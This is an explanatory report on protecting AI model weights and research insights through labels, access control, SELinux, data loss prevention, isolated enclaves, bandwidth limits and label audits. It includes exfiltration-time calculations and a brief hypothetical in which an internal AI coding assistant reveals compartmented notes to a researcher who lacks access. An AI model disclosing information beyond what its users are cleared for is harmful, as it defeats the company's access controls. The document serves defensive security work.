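2. The access software looks up facts about her and the laptop. The staff directory lists her as cleared for Highly restricted material and as a member of HERON until the end of the month. The device register shows that the company owns the laptop and that its software is up to date.
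3. The software finds the checkpoint's label in the catalogue.
4. It compares these facts with the handling rules for that label, which let HERON evaluators run tests on a dedicated server but not download the weights.
5. The key service checks that the server is running approved software, then sends it the decryption key. The laptop never receives the key or the weights.
6. The software logs the time, the evaluator, the laptop, the file's hash and label, the version of the rules, and the decision.

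If someone had labelled the checkpoint Internal by mistake, every step would still have worked as designed, and any employee with an up-to-date laptop could have used the model.

Encryption extends the label's effect beyond the storage system. A backup of the encrypted file is unreadable, wherever it is stored, until the key service approves a request for the key. No checks apply after decryption, so if a program writes the weights to an ordinary disk, this process doesn't protect that copy. The key service should therefore release the key only to a server that cannot save the weights elsewhere.

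A new label affects only later requests. If the owner raises a model's level on Tuesday, a server that received the key on Monday can keep using it. At SL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend giving administrators elevated access for one task at a time and removing it automatically after a set period. Keys for weights could expire in the same way, perhaps daily. The log should record the label that applied when the software allowed or refused the request, because an investigator may read the entry months later, after the label has changed.

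### Access rules based on attributes

The simplest access systems grant permissions by job, so that every engineer can open engineering files. This is role-based access control, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include at SL2. It becomes unwieldy when access depends on several things at once. A company with 20 teams, 3 offices and 2 compartments, each of which a person may or may not belong to, could need

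20 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 240 roles.

At SL3 they recommend attribute-based access control, in which software decides each request from facts about the person, the file and the circumstances, such as the person's project and location and the condition of their device. The example company could replace its 240 roles with one rule:

```
allow the request if:
    the person's clearance is at least the file's level
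    and the person belongs to every compartment on the label
    and the company owns the device and keeps it up to date
    and the person is at an approved location
    and the handling rules for this label permit the action
otherwise refuse, and log the refusal
```

The rule covers a new checkpoint as soon as it has a label. When someone leaves HERON, an administrator changes one entry in the membership list and that person loses access to every HERON file.

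The rule works reliably only if the facts it uses are correct. If nobody updates the staff directory when an engineer changes teams, she keeps her old access and no error message appears. Anyone who can edit the directory can give themselves access, so it needs about as much protection as the encryption keys.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI assistants with broad access to a company's code might reveal compartmented information to people who have no right to it. A researcher outside QUARTZ could ask a coding assistant why a training run is so efficient, and the assistant could answer from QUARTZ notes that the researcher cannot open. The company can prevent this by applying the rule to both the assistant and the person asking, and by giving the answer the highest label of anything the assistant read for it.

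### Rules that users cannot override

On most computers, the owner of a file decides who else can open it, an arrangement called discretionary access control. A researcher who owns a checkpoint can share it with everyone on the server with one command, and so can a malicious program running under her account. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets the policy and the operating system enforces it on everyone, including the file's owner.

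The best-known example is SELinux, an addition to Linux that the NSA originally developed. It gives a label to every file and every running program. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) first checks the ordinary permissions and then looks for an SELinux rule that allows the action. If it finds none, it refuses. A rule for the example company might be:

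```
allow evaluator_t heron_weights_t:file { getattr open read };
```

This rule lets evaluation programs read HERON weights. Without a similar rule for the email program, nobody can attach the weights to an email, not even the file's owner or an administrator whose account the policy covers.

SELinux also has a multilevel mode, in which a program can read files at or below its own level but can write only at its own level. A program that reads Highly restricted weights therefore can't save a copy in an Internal folder, even by accident. It can't save a harmless test score there either, so a trusted program or a person has to check results and lower their labels.

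The protection applies only on the machine itself. A computer without SELinux ignores the label, and some network storage doesn't pass it on. An administrator who can change the policy can also switch the whole system to a mode that logs violations without blocking them. SELinux is known for being hard to configure, and people sometimes turn it off because it has broken a program they need. It suits the few servers that store and run weights, where the same programs run every day, better than it suits a researcher's workstation.

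As an SL3 measure for algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to keep insights only on filesystems that support security tags, and to record each file's compartment, sensitivity and handling rules in its tag. The operating system then restricts input and output based on the tags. It might block a program from writing a tagged file to an unapproved folder or syncing it to outside cloud storage, or let only certain programs open it. They mention SELinux as one way to do this. The tags record levels set by the formal classification policy, which is also an SL3 measure.

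### Inspect what leaves

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects emails, uploads and other transfers, and blocks or quarantines those that break handling rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add DLP at SL3, along with limits on USB drives, screenshots and the clipboard.

Most DLP products can search for patterns in text. A payment card number, for example, has a known length and a final digit that software can calculate from the others. A company can add its own patterns, such as a compartment's codeword or a phrase from a training recipe. Pattern searches suit documents because people usually send them without changing the wording.

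A text search can find almost nothing to match in weights, because the numbers in a secret model look much like those in a public one. The catalogue's hashes match only exact copies. DLP for weights therefore has to rely on the label, the file format, the size of the transfer and its destination. A rule that blocks every file labelled HERON, and every transfer above 1 GB to an outside address, will stop an engineer who uploads a checkpoint to the wrong place, but it is a much weaker defence against someone who has planned a theft.

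False alarms limit DLP even for documents. Suppose 1,000 employees each send 50 messages or files a day, and 10 of the 50,000 contain something they shouldn't. A filter that catches 90% of the bad transfers and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones raises

9 + (49,990 × 1%) ≈ 509 alerts a day,

of which about 1 in 57 is real. These figures are invented, but leaks are rare in any company, so most alerts will be false unless the filter is extremely precise. Labels can help here. An email with a Restricted attachment and an outside recipient breaks a rule whatever the attachment contains, so the software has less to guess.

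No filter can match a pattern in a conversation or recognise a secret that someone has reworded. Filters also can't stop people from looking at sensitive information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which hired hackers visited 46 companies in eight countries and tried to capture sensitive information by sight. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

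### Follow the copies

At SL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues move DLP into the kernel and add tainting, which means marking everything that comes from a sensitive file. When a program opens a HERON file, the kernel also marks the copies, exports and temporary files the program then produces. The kernel stops marked data from reaching a USB drive, an unmanaged network folder or an unapproved program unless someone authorised an exemption, which goes in the log.

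Tainting would fix much of the conversion problem. An engineer's conversion script may drop the label from the file header, but the kernel records that the script read a HERON file and marks all 40 shards. This works even if the engineer forgets about the label and the script's author didn't plan for labels.

The drawback is that marks spread too far. When an evaluation script reads 2 TB of HERON weights and writes a one-line score, the score is marked HERON too. A text editor that opened a Restricted note in the morning may mark a lunch invitation Restricted in the afternoon. Much of what the company produces ends up at the top level unless someone can remove marks quickly, but marks protect little if anyone can remove them.

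The earlier example of Dr Chen, who needs a summary of another team's training recipe, shows how release might work at SL4. Two authorised members of ALPINE approve the summary. A dedicated transfer system adds a marker unique to her copy and re-encrypts it with the key of her compartment, SUMMIT. The kernel on SUMMIT's machines then marks each document she writes that draws on the summary, though it can't track what she remembers. If the text later appears at a competitor, the marker shows which transfer it came from.

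SL4 also gives each compartment its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE files. This protection works even if a file has the wrong level, as long as it is in the right compartment.

### What RAND asks for weights

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights has no measure for labelling weight files. It instead recommends restricting where weights can be and which programs can access them. Its closest equivalent to classification is at SL4, where the company designates details of the security system itself as sensitive.

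| Level | Main measures for insights (2026) | Main measures for weights (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Access by role; informal need-to-know sharing | Weights on servers only; a way to prevent stray copies, or regular searches for them |
| SL3 | Formal classification; filesystem tags with input/output restrictions; attribute-based access; DLP | A few central locations; no direct read access; approval by several people for each full copy |
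| SL4 | Kernel-level DLP with tainting; separate keys for each compartment | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Staff confined to one top compartment; physical transfers between compartments | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that can run the model but not release the weights |

The most important difference is the SL3 rule against reading weights directly. An access system for documents decides who can read them, but RAND wants even authorised staff to work with weights through an interface that makes copying hard. One option is a reviewed service that accepts text and returns only the model's output. Another lets researchers run any code on a machine that limits how much data can leave. The third gives them free use of the weights on an isolated network, in a room where nobody can bring in or take out a storage device.

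RAND suggests allowing no more than 100 people to use the output-limited machines, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to make copies. Some of its experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

The two reports are meant to be used together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their levels on the levels for weights, so a company that wants SL3 under both would have central storage, restricted interfaces and labels. The contrast between the reports still suggests that labels are a secondary defence for weights but a primary one for everything written about how to make them.

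### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1; Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips, and leaves many ordinary controls to later versions.

The design puts one protected network inside another. The outer network, where researchers do most of their work, has no connection to the internet. It contains "Weight Enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Each enclave occupies a single site. It runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can program interactively inside it. Enclaves at different sites can't connect to each other directly, so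 any transfer too large for the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

Two people must authorise operations on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest personnel clearance. The company can enforce the two-person rule with software or by splitting a secret key between them. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in the rooms that house the network.

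Those clearances come from a scale of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, which rank jobs by the access they involve and are easy to confuse with data labels. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers custodians of the weights. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts, staff at SenL-4 must give notice of travel, and staff at SenL-5 accept restrictions after they leave the company. Background checks recur every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

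Access software would compare a person's SenL, along with other facts, with a file's label. Files don't have SenLs themselves, and a custodian of weights with SenL-5 may still have no right to read research notes. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop foreign intelligence services, or needs the government's help.

The draft sorts models into just two categories. A "covered model" has passed a capability threshold that the developer has designated as needing SL5 protection, and lower-risk models stay outside the enclaves. The draft also has something like a label for incoming data. Outside material waits in a separate staging area until the company has screened it for attacks on AI systems. The company records which version of the detector it used so that it can rescan the data when detectors improve. Thiergart and colleagues concede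 that no current detector is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

### How long a theft would take

The last barrier around an enclave is a hardware limit on how much data can leave. The limit applies to authorised users, hackers and the models, and it works even if nobody notices an attempt to exceed it. Thiergart and colleagues list the right threshold as an open question.

Suppose the limit is 10 GB a day, roughly the capacity of a one-megabit-per-second connection. For a model with 2 TB of weights, a thief would need

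2,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per day = 200 days.

For a copy compressed to 0.5 TB, the time falls to

500 GB ÷ 10 GB per day = 50 days.

RAND advises planning for the compressed copy. It adds that many large models consist of "experts", sections that handle different inputs, so a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. The table compares the 10 GB limit with two examples from RAND.

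| Limit on output | All 2 TB | Compressed copy, 0.5 TB | A quarter of the compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB a day | 200 days | 50 days | 12.5 days |
| 50 GB a month (RAND, SL5) | 40 months | 10 months | 2.5 months |
| 5% of the weights a year (RAND, SL4) | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

Oddly, the SL5 example is looser than the SL4 one for a model of this size. The two would match for a 12 TB model. At SL5, though, several people must review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, so the cap is a backstop.

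One of RAND's SL3 examples allows up to 50 researcher accounts to take out 1 GB of output each per month. Together they could take out 600 GB a year, which is more than the whole compressed copy. Another example limits total output to less than 1% of the weights a year, which is 20 GB here. A company would have to choose between these two limits. It should also set one limit for all its enclaves together, since a thief with access to five copies of the model could take a fifth from each and finish in 10 days instead of 50.

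These times assume that the thief uses the entire limit, which would leave no capacity for legitimate work and would be noticed within hours. A thief who used only a tenth of it to avoid attention would need 500 days to take the compressed copy. By then the model might be well behind the best models that anyone can download.

The method depends on useful output being far smaller than the weights. At about 4 bytes per token, a 1,000-token reply is 4 KB, so a limit of 10 GB a day allows 2.5 million replies. That is ample for a company's own researchers but far too little for a popular chatbot. The draft deals mainly with a developer that uses its best models internally to automate AI research. Experts consulted by RAND argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others called them ineffective and severely damaging to legitimate work. Differences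 in output size probably explain some of this disagreement, since a limit too high to affect one team could still shut down another team's product.

### What isolation leaves for labels to do

Inside an enclave, a wrong label does little harm to the weights' secrecy, because a checkpoint wrongly marked Internal is still behind the same locked doors and subject to the same 10 GB limit. This is a strong argument for isolating the most valuable weights before perfecting the labelling scheme.

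The same mistake is serious if the label determines where the file goes. If the training system uses labels to choose between the enclave and an ordinary research server, the checkpoint labelled Internal ends up on the server, and someone could copy a compressed version out over a one-gigabit connection in little more than an hour. A company can reduce this risk by running training jobs for large models only inside the enclave, so that the weights start there whatever their label. It still needs to make and record a decision about each file that someone wants to take out.

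Bandwidth limits also don't protect small secrets. At 10 GB a day, a two-line note on a training method would cross the boundary in about two milliseconds. An encryption key would take even less time, and a fine-tuning adapter might take less than an hour. Keys can stay in dedicated hardware, but researchers have to share notes, code and slides, and the company has few ways to protect these other than labels, compartments and DLP.

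Label-based controls are weakest for the material that most needs them. A server can enforce the rule for a weights file every time, but it cannot stop a researcher from describing a labelled document to a friend. The experts in the 2026 study ranked human intelligence operations, such as recruiting or tricking employees, as the top threat, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that technical controls alone cannot prevent careless talk. A label still tells the researcher that the subject is sensitive, and it makes bulk theft of documents harder.

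### The cost to research

Most of these controls slow people down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice the constraints at SL3 and expect SL4 and SL5 to change how the whole organisation works. Even the experts who stressed these drawbacks generally accepted that the security need was real.

Approvals are the easiest cost to estimate. Suppose researchers make 200 requests a week for information from other compartments, and each takes half an hour from each of two approvers:

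200 × 2 × 0.5 = 200 hours a week,

or five full-time staff. A large developer can afford that. The greater loss comes from questions that researchers stop asking because the answer takes two days, and nobody can count those.

Restricted tools delay work on the weights themselves. RAND points out that popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings requires full access to the weights, so it fails the SL3 rules outside an isolated network. In an enclave, a researcher has to wait for testing and signing even to change one line of an experiment. Training one model across several sites may become impossible, because the sites have to constantly exchange huge updates. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative alternative, which is to carry the updates between sites on drives once a day.

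Companies can avoid some of this burden. The draft suggests that a powerful model inside an enclave could write a short experiment plan for weaker models outside to carry out. Companies can also make the permitted route the fastest, for example by providing an approved evaluation service that starts in a minute, so that staff are less tempted to copy a checkpoint to a private server.

New rules also need a trial. SELinux's log-only mode and similar settings in DLP products let a security team see what a rule would block before enforcing it. If a two-week trial shows that a rule would have stopped 300 legitimate transfers and one mistake, the team can correct the labels or narrow the rule before turning it on. The trial should have an end date, because the rule doesn't protect anything while it is in log-only mode.

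## Find unlabelled assets and measure labelling errors

Most access rules and filters act on labels, so they may miss an unlabelled checkpoint, such as one that a researcher saved with a private script. A developer has to search its storage for unlabelled files, a task called discovery, and check whether its existing labels are right.

### How a search recognises files

A discovery tool scans workstations, servers and cloud storage and works out what each file probably contains. The simplest tools match keywords and patterns (regular expressions), as DLP filters do. They match words regardless of context, so a search for HERON also returns an email about birdwatching. Other tools rely on metadata.

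Machine-learning classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. In their 2023 draft, Newhouse and colleagues considered this the most capable automatic method, but complex to run because it needs enough examples of every category.

All these methods can fail when they lack context. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a data field called "age", which might hold a person's age or the time a system may keep a temporary file. Rewriting the instructions to a language model didn't reliably fix the problem, but showing it the source code and where the data came from did. Meta now settles about 85% of cases with fixed rules and sends the rest to a language model, which uses roughly 400 times as much computing per case. An AI developer could similarly use fixed rules for weights and a language model for research notes.

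### Signs of weights and of research notes

Weights are fairly easy to recognise as weights. The table lists the signs a scanner can use.

| Sign | What the scanner checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The extension, and the header that formats such as safetensors require | Encrypted files, archives and private formats |
| Size | Files above a threshold, such as 10 GB | Adapters and small shards |
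| Structure | Names and shapes of the blocks of numbers, compared with the company's own models | Files whose converter renamed or repacked the blocks |
| Known hash | An exact match in the catalogue | Any altered copy |
| Location | Folders and accounts that training teams use | Copies that someone has moved elsewhere |

File size is only a rough guide to whether an unlabelled file contains model weights. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) used a model with 27 billion parameters that took up about 17 GB in a 4-bit format and 28 GB in an 8-bit one. Multiplying the number of parameters by the bits per parameter gives 13.5 GB and 27 GB, so a scanner that looked for those exact sizes would miss both files. A scanner that flagged every file over 10 GB would find them, but it would also flag many videos and datasets.

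Combining signs makes sense. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tests a detector for unapproved AI agents on company computers, concludes that using many kinds of evidence catches more agents, and that a detection is more reliable when several kinds agree. An early version of the detector wrongly flagged harmless use of git, a common programming tool, as an AI agent because of a single setting on the machine, so the detector now also requires an outgoing connection. A search for weights could likewise run an automatic check on any file with one sign, and alert a person only when two or three agree. The detector can also identify a locally running model by the software it loads or the network port it opens, which might reveal a stray copy that a file search has missed.

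Telling secret weights from harmless ones is harder. Researchers download public models constantly, so most of the weights on a research server may be copies of these. The scanner can exclude copies of popular public models by checking file hashes against a list. The remaining weights have to be identified by a person or from a record of the training run.

Research notes have no distinctive format or size. *SafeGPT* (2026) describes a filter that inspects employees' prompts before they reach a language model, and its three stages would also suit stored notes. The filter first searches for text with a known pattern, such as access keys. It then uses a model trained on company text to identify internal project names, and finally compares the prompt with internal documents. The last stage could find a reworded training recipe that omits its codeword.

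In Help Net Security's *Meta open-sources AI tool to automatically classify sensitive documents*, a Meta engineer says the company built a language-model tool to classify its own documents because regular expressions "weren't sufficient". The tool can store each file's hash beside its classification, much as a label catalogue does.

A scanner needs permission to read nearly everything, and it produces a list of where the sensitive files are, which would be very useful to a thief. The developer should run the scanner on its own machines and give each report the highest label of anything the report describes.

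### NIST's test of commercial tools

The 2026 guide by Newhouse and colleagues also reports the labels that four commercial scanners gave the same 25,884 invented files. The files came from records of fictional patients, and each contained none, some or all of twelve types of data. Each scanner used its own schema, the categories and rules that staff had set up for it.

| Tool | Categories | Labels it applied |
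|---|---|---|
| ActiveNav Discovery Center | Privacy, personal credit and health information, each low, medium or high | 12,431 files marked Privacy HIGH and 10,363 marked Health Information HIGH |
| IBM Guardium Discover and Classify | One category for all twelve data types | "Sensitive personal", plus a score for each file's importance |
| Thales CipherTrust | Personal, medical and financial data | Labels showing which types of data a file contained, such as passport numbers |
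| Trellix DLP Discover | Privacy, health and payment data, each low, medium or high according to the number of instances | Privacy Medium for files with private details and Health Info Low for health records |

ActiveNav put 48% of the files in its top privacy category, while Trellix gave private details a medium label. People had written different rules for each tool, so neither result is necessarily wrong. But a transfer filter that blocked only "high" files would treat the same patient record differently depending on which tool had scanned it. The team advises testing a schema on a small subset of files first and recording how many labels each version produces.

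The exercise is weak evidence that discovery would protect an AI developer. The files held personal data and no AI assets, and the team told each tool which folder to search, so the tools never had to find a forgotten server. The project also did not validate its schemas or test whether the labels led to any protection.

The guide also reports no error rates, although the team could have measured them. A script had generated most of the files, so the team knew what was in them. The script had written records both with field names such as "Passport #" and without them, and comparing the tools' results on the two would have shown how much they depend on such clues. Newhouse and colleagues published the guide as a draft on 12 February 2026 and took comments until 30 March. NIST's publication history lists no final version.

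### How accurate classifiers are

Other recent studies do measure accuracy, though none tests AI research notes or weights. The most useful warning comes from *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026), which trained classifiers on leaked US diplomatic cables that officials had already graded for sensitivity. A simple classifier scored 99.0% on the raw text but 86.3% on a cleaned set of 16,000 cables.

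The cleaning removed leftover markings that the classifier had apparently been relying on, such as a "(C)" for Confidential at the start of a paragraph. The two sets may also have differed in their mix of cables, so the markings might not explain the whole drop. Still, a vendor's score on marked documents is a poor guide to how well its classifier will find unlabelled files, which lack such markings.

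The best classifier on the cleaned cables, the language model BERT, classified 89.1% of them correctly. Its recall, the share of sensitive cables it found, was 86.7%, so it missed about 13% of the sensitive cables.

Dobrovolskyi compared classification methods on 1,000 synthetic documents. A set of 48 regular expressions classified 52.7% correctly, including 84% of passwords and other credentials but 0% of confidential documents, which rarely follow a fixed pattern. A language model that Dobrovolskyi fine-tuned for the task, and that runs on a company's own computer, classified 95.0% correctly. It wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless documents, while four commercial models from 2025 wrongly flagged 22% to 63%. Dobrovolskyi did not tune the prompts for those four models, and newer models have since replaced them, so the gap may be much smaller now.

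Dobrovolskyi also built both the tool and the benchmark, which usually inflates the tool's score. To check the benchmark's labels, two reviewers relabelled 200 documents without seeing the originals. The model had disagreed with the benchmark on 25 of them, and the reviewers judged the benchmark wrong in 15 of those cases, which suggests that a benchmark can contain more errors than the classifier it is used to test. With those 15 labels corrected and five ambiguous documents removed, the model scored 90.8% on this subset.

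Scores fall when sensitivity depends on judgement, as it does for research notes. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested whether language models could find sentences that US law lets the government withhold because they reveal officials' deliberations before a decision. The best version of a small local model found 80% of these sentences, but only 54% of the sentences it flagged met that definition. When the prompt had no examples or reasoning steps, the model found 46% of them. A larger current model would probably do better, but developers should test it on their own notes before relying on it.

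### Why rare files cause so many false alarms

Sensitive material was common in the collections these studies used, making up about half of the cables and 29% of the sentences. It may be extremely rare in a company's storage, and false alarms can then far outnumber the correct ones, as they do in DLP.

Suppose 1,000 sensitive files are hidden among 10 million. A classifier finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

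true alarms: 1,000 × 95% = 950

false alarms: 9,999,000 × 1% = 99,990.

Only 950 of the 100,940 alarms are real, or about 1 in 106. At one minute per alarm, checking them would take a full-time employee about 42 weeks, and 50 sensitive files would still be undetected. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 harmless files. At the 2% false-positive rate that Dobrovolskyi measured, it would produce almost 200,000 false alarms.

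A cheap first filter helps a great deal. Suppose a check of formats and locations cuts the pool to 50,000 files and keeps 900 of the 1,000 sensitive ones. If the classifier performs as before, it finds

900 × 95% = 855 sensitive files

and wrongly flags

49,100 × 1% = 491 harmless ones.

Now nearly two thirds of the alarms are real, and one person can check them in three days, but the search misses 145 sensitive files instead of 50. This is usually a good trade for weights, because the format check is easy to run and reliable. For notes, a location filter might discard sensitive files that someone put in the wrong place.

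### Audit the labels

Discovery looks for missing labels. An audit measures how many of the existing ones are wrong, and a developer can run it in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of files from each level, and another from files that have no label.
2. Hide the current labels, including headers and codewords, but give reviewers the facts they need. For weights, these are the training record and test results.
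3. Have two people with suitable clearance assign a level to each file, without consulting each other.
4. Ask the asset's owner or a third reviewer to settle disagreements.
5. Count labels that are too low separately from labels that are too high.

Suppose 300 files from one level show no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

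One percent may still be a lot of files. The table gives invented results for a company that samples 300 files at each level.

| Current label | Files | Too low in sample | Estimated total too low | Too high in sample | Estimated total too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 20,000 | 0 | Probably under 200 | Not possible | None |
| Internal | 1,000,000 | 3 | 10,000 | 15 | 50,000 |
| Restricted | 100,000 | 6 | 2,000 | 60 | 20,000 |
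| Highly restricted | 5,000 | Not possible | None | 90 | 1,500 |

Labels that are too low are twice as common in the Restricted sample as in the Internal one, but the Internal level contains an estimated five times as many under-labelled files. These estimates are imprecise, since three errors in a sample of 300 are consistent with anything from about 2,000 to 29,000 under-labelled Internal files. The table doesn't show how serious each error is, so reviewers should note whether a file belonged one level higher or was a copy of the company's best model.

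A small random sample will probably miss sensitive files when they are very rare. If 1,000 of 10 million files are sensitive, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including at least one. The auditor should also take a targeted sample of large files, recent transfers and folders that training teams use, and report its results separately.

The US State Department has audited real secrets in this way. Its software learned from past decisions about whether to declassify 25-year-old cables or keep them secret, and had reviewed 450,000 such cables by June 2024 (State Department, *AI Pilot Results*, 2024). *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes two rounds of checks on cables from 1998. Reviewers agreed with 99.9% of the sampled decisions to declassify in the first round and 99.5% in the second. For the much rarer decisions to keep a cable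 secret, they agreed with 86.9% and then 58.1%.

The drop in agreement in the second round came mostly from reviewers misreading the guidance, and the department fixed it by explaining the policy again. Audit results depend on the reviewers as well as the labels, so a sudden drop in agreement is a reason to check the instructions before retraining anything. Even a high agreement rate can leave many disputed releases. If software clears 100,000 cables and reviewers would dispute 0.5% of its decisions, 500 releases would be in dispute.

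Samples of unflagged files are just as easy to misread. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a language model to find posts in which AI agents disclosed private details about their owners. Annotators confirmed 463 of 600 flagged posts (77%) and found disclosures in 6 of 361 unflagged ones (1.7%). The 1.7% is a share of unflagged posts, so the model could still have missed a large share of all disclosures, although the study calls such misses rare. At these rates, a model that flags 1,000 posts finds about 772 disclosures. It misses about 166, or 18% of the total, if it leaves 10,000 posts unflagged, and about 1,660, or 68%, if it leaves 100,000 unflagged.

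### Which measures to track

The share of files with any label is the easiest figure to report and one of the worst, because a script that marks every file Internal raises it to 100% whether or not the labels are correct. Meta had a milder version of this problem when it trialled a broad new rule that let its software decide more cases automatically but made it miss more data in one sensitive category. Meta was tracking both figures, so it narrowed the rule before using it.

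Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way. About 98% of the State Department's 1998 cables were eventually declassified, so a program that declassified every cable would have been about 98% accurate and would have released every secret. Measuring recall for each sensitive category reveals this failure.

Raw agreement between reviewers also looks better than it is when one answer dominates. Suppose two reviewers each mark 98% of files Internal and 2% Restricted. They would agree by chance on

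0.98² + 0.02² = 96.08% of files.

If they actually agree on 97%, they have done little better than chance. Cohen's kappa measures the improvement as a share of the most that was possible:

(97% − 96.08%) ÷ (100% − 96.08%) ≈ 0.23,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A score that low suggests that the definitions of the levels are unclear.

A developer should also keep human-reviewed labels separate from those suggested by software. When Meta scored a classifier against the same model's earlier labels, it appeared to improve, but staff found that the gains were drift when they compared it with human-reviewed labels.

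These measures are harder to inflate:

- the estimated number of files at each level whose label is too low, and separately too high
- the share of planted test files that a search finds, such as dummy checkpoints full of random numbers
- the number of weights files that a search finds but the register lacks
- the time between a file's creation and its first correct label
- the number of provisional labels past their review date
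- the number of false alarms for each real find.

A developer can also estimate how many stray copies its searches have missed, with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose a search by file format finds 80 unregistered copies of weights, a separate search of transfer logs finds 60, and 48 copies appear in both. The logs led to 48 of the 80 copies that the format search found, or 60%. If they caught the same share of all copies, the total is

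60 ÷ 60% = 100.

The two searches together found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 copies, so about eight are probably still missing. The estimate assumes that the searches miss copies independently. Both might miss an encrypted copy on an old portable drive, in which case the true number is higher.

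## Why staff mislabel, and what real leaks show

An audit can count wrong labels, but it doesn't explain why people chose them. The longest record of people labelling secrets comes from the US government, which has counted its classification decisions for decades. The counts are useful for understanding how one mistake spreads, though they are a poor measure of how often officials are wrong.

### What the US government has counted

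In the 2004 fiscal year, 4,007 US officials had the authority to make original classification decisions, and agencies reported 351,150 such decisions (Information Security Oversight Office, *Report to the President 2004*). Derivative decisions, which apply an existing classification, are counted separately. By 2011 the number of officials with this authority had fallen to 2,362, the fewest on record, and original decisions fell 43% in that year (infoDOCKET, *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President*, 2012). Agencies made 39,240 original decisions in 2016, 89% fewer than in 2004 (Price, *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President*, 2017).

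That looks like restraint. But agencies also reported 55,206,368 derivative decisions in 2016, 5% more than the year before, or

55,206,368 ÷ 39,240 ≈ 1,407

for each original one. The ratio is rough, because staff also copy classifications from earlier years. Still, if an official grades a subject too high, hundreds of people may repeat the mistake without ever considering the question themselves. The same thing happens at an AI developer when a wrong project setting labels every checkpoint in a run.

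These counts are not error rates. Original decisions might fall because officials became more careful, because existing guides already covered most subjects, or because agencies changed how they counted. The next year's total, 58,501, would be a rise of 49%, and it's hard to believe the government's secrets changed that much in twelve months. The counts also miss under-classification, because a document that someone failed to mark leaves no decision to count.

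The US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, measured errors more directly in 2006. Its auditors examined 111 classified documents from the office of the Secretary of Defense. They questioned the classification of 29 (26%) and found at least one marking error in 92 (83%). The sample wasn't random, so the percentages describe only those documents. Software that writes a developer's labels should prevent most marking errors, such as a missing date, but it does much less to prevent labels that are complete but give the wrong level.

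### Why people mark too high, and why they mark too low

Officials risk more by failing to mark a secret than by marking something unnecessarily, even though Executive Order 13526 allows penalties for wrongly classifying information as well as for disclosing it. An official who fails to mark a secret may lose a career over it, because the people harmed by a leak complain. One who marks a harmless memo Secret will probably never hear about it again, because the people who could have used the memo don't know that it exists.

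The effect on borderline cases can be large. Suppose an employee is unsure whether a note should be Restricted. A wrong Internal label would cost her and the company the equivalent of 1,000 minutes. A wrong Restricted label would cost her one minute and her colleagues another 60 in access requests. Let *p* be the chance that the note really is Restricted. If she considers only her own time, she will choose the higher level when

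*p* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1,

which is when *p* is above about 0.1%. If she also counts her colleagues' time, the 1 becomes 61 and the threshold rises to about 5.7%. She will therefore over-mark every note between those two figures, and from her own point of view she is right to. The numbers are invented, but the gap exists wherever other people pay for caution.

Staff at an AI developer may often have the opposite incentive, to label too low. A researcher might wait two days for a colleague's comments on a training recipe marked Highly restricted, but get them the same afternoon if it is marked Internal. If someone steals the recipe, the company may find out a year later or never, and it will struggle to trace the theft to a label. A developer should therefore expect too many high labels on documents that few people need, such as management papers, and too many low labels on files that teams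 share every day. The low labels are more dangerous, and a company that has only read about government secrecy might not look for them.

Lawyers defending Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer charged with stealing trade secrets about AI hardware, accused Google of both mistakes. They told the jury that some of the documents Ding copied had no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). They also said that others, including a picture of a cartoon, were marked "Confidential" and shouldn't have been, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports. These are allegations, and the lawyers had a strong reason to make Google look careless. One of them also offered a simpler explanation for the mislabelling than incentives: "No one seemed to know what the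 system was."

### Do the usual remedies work?

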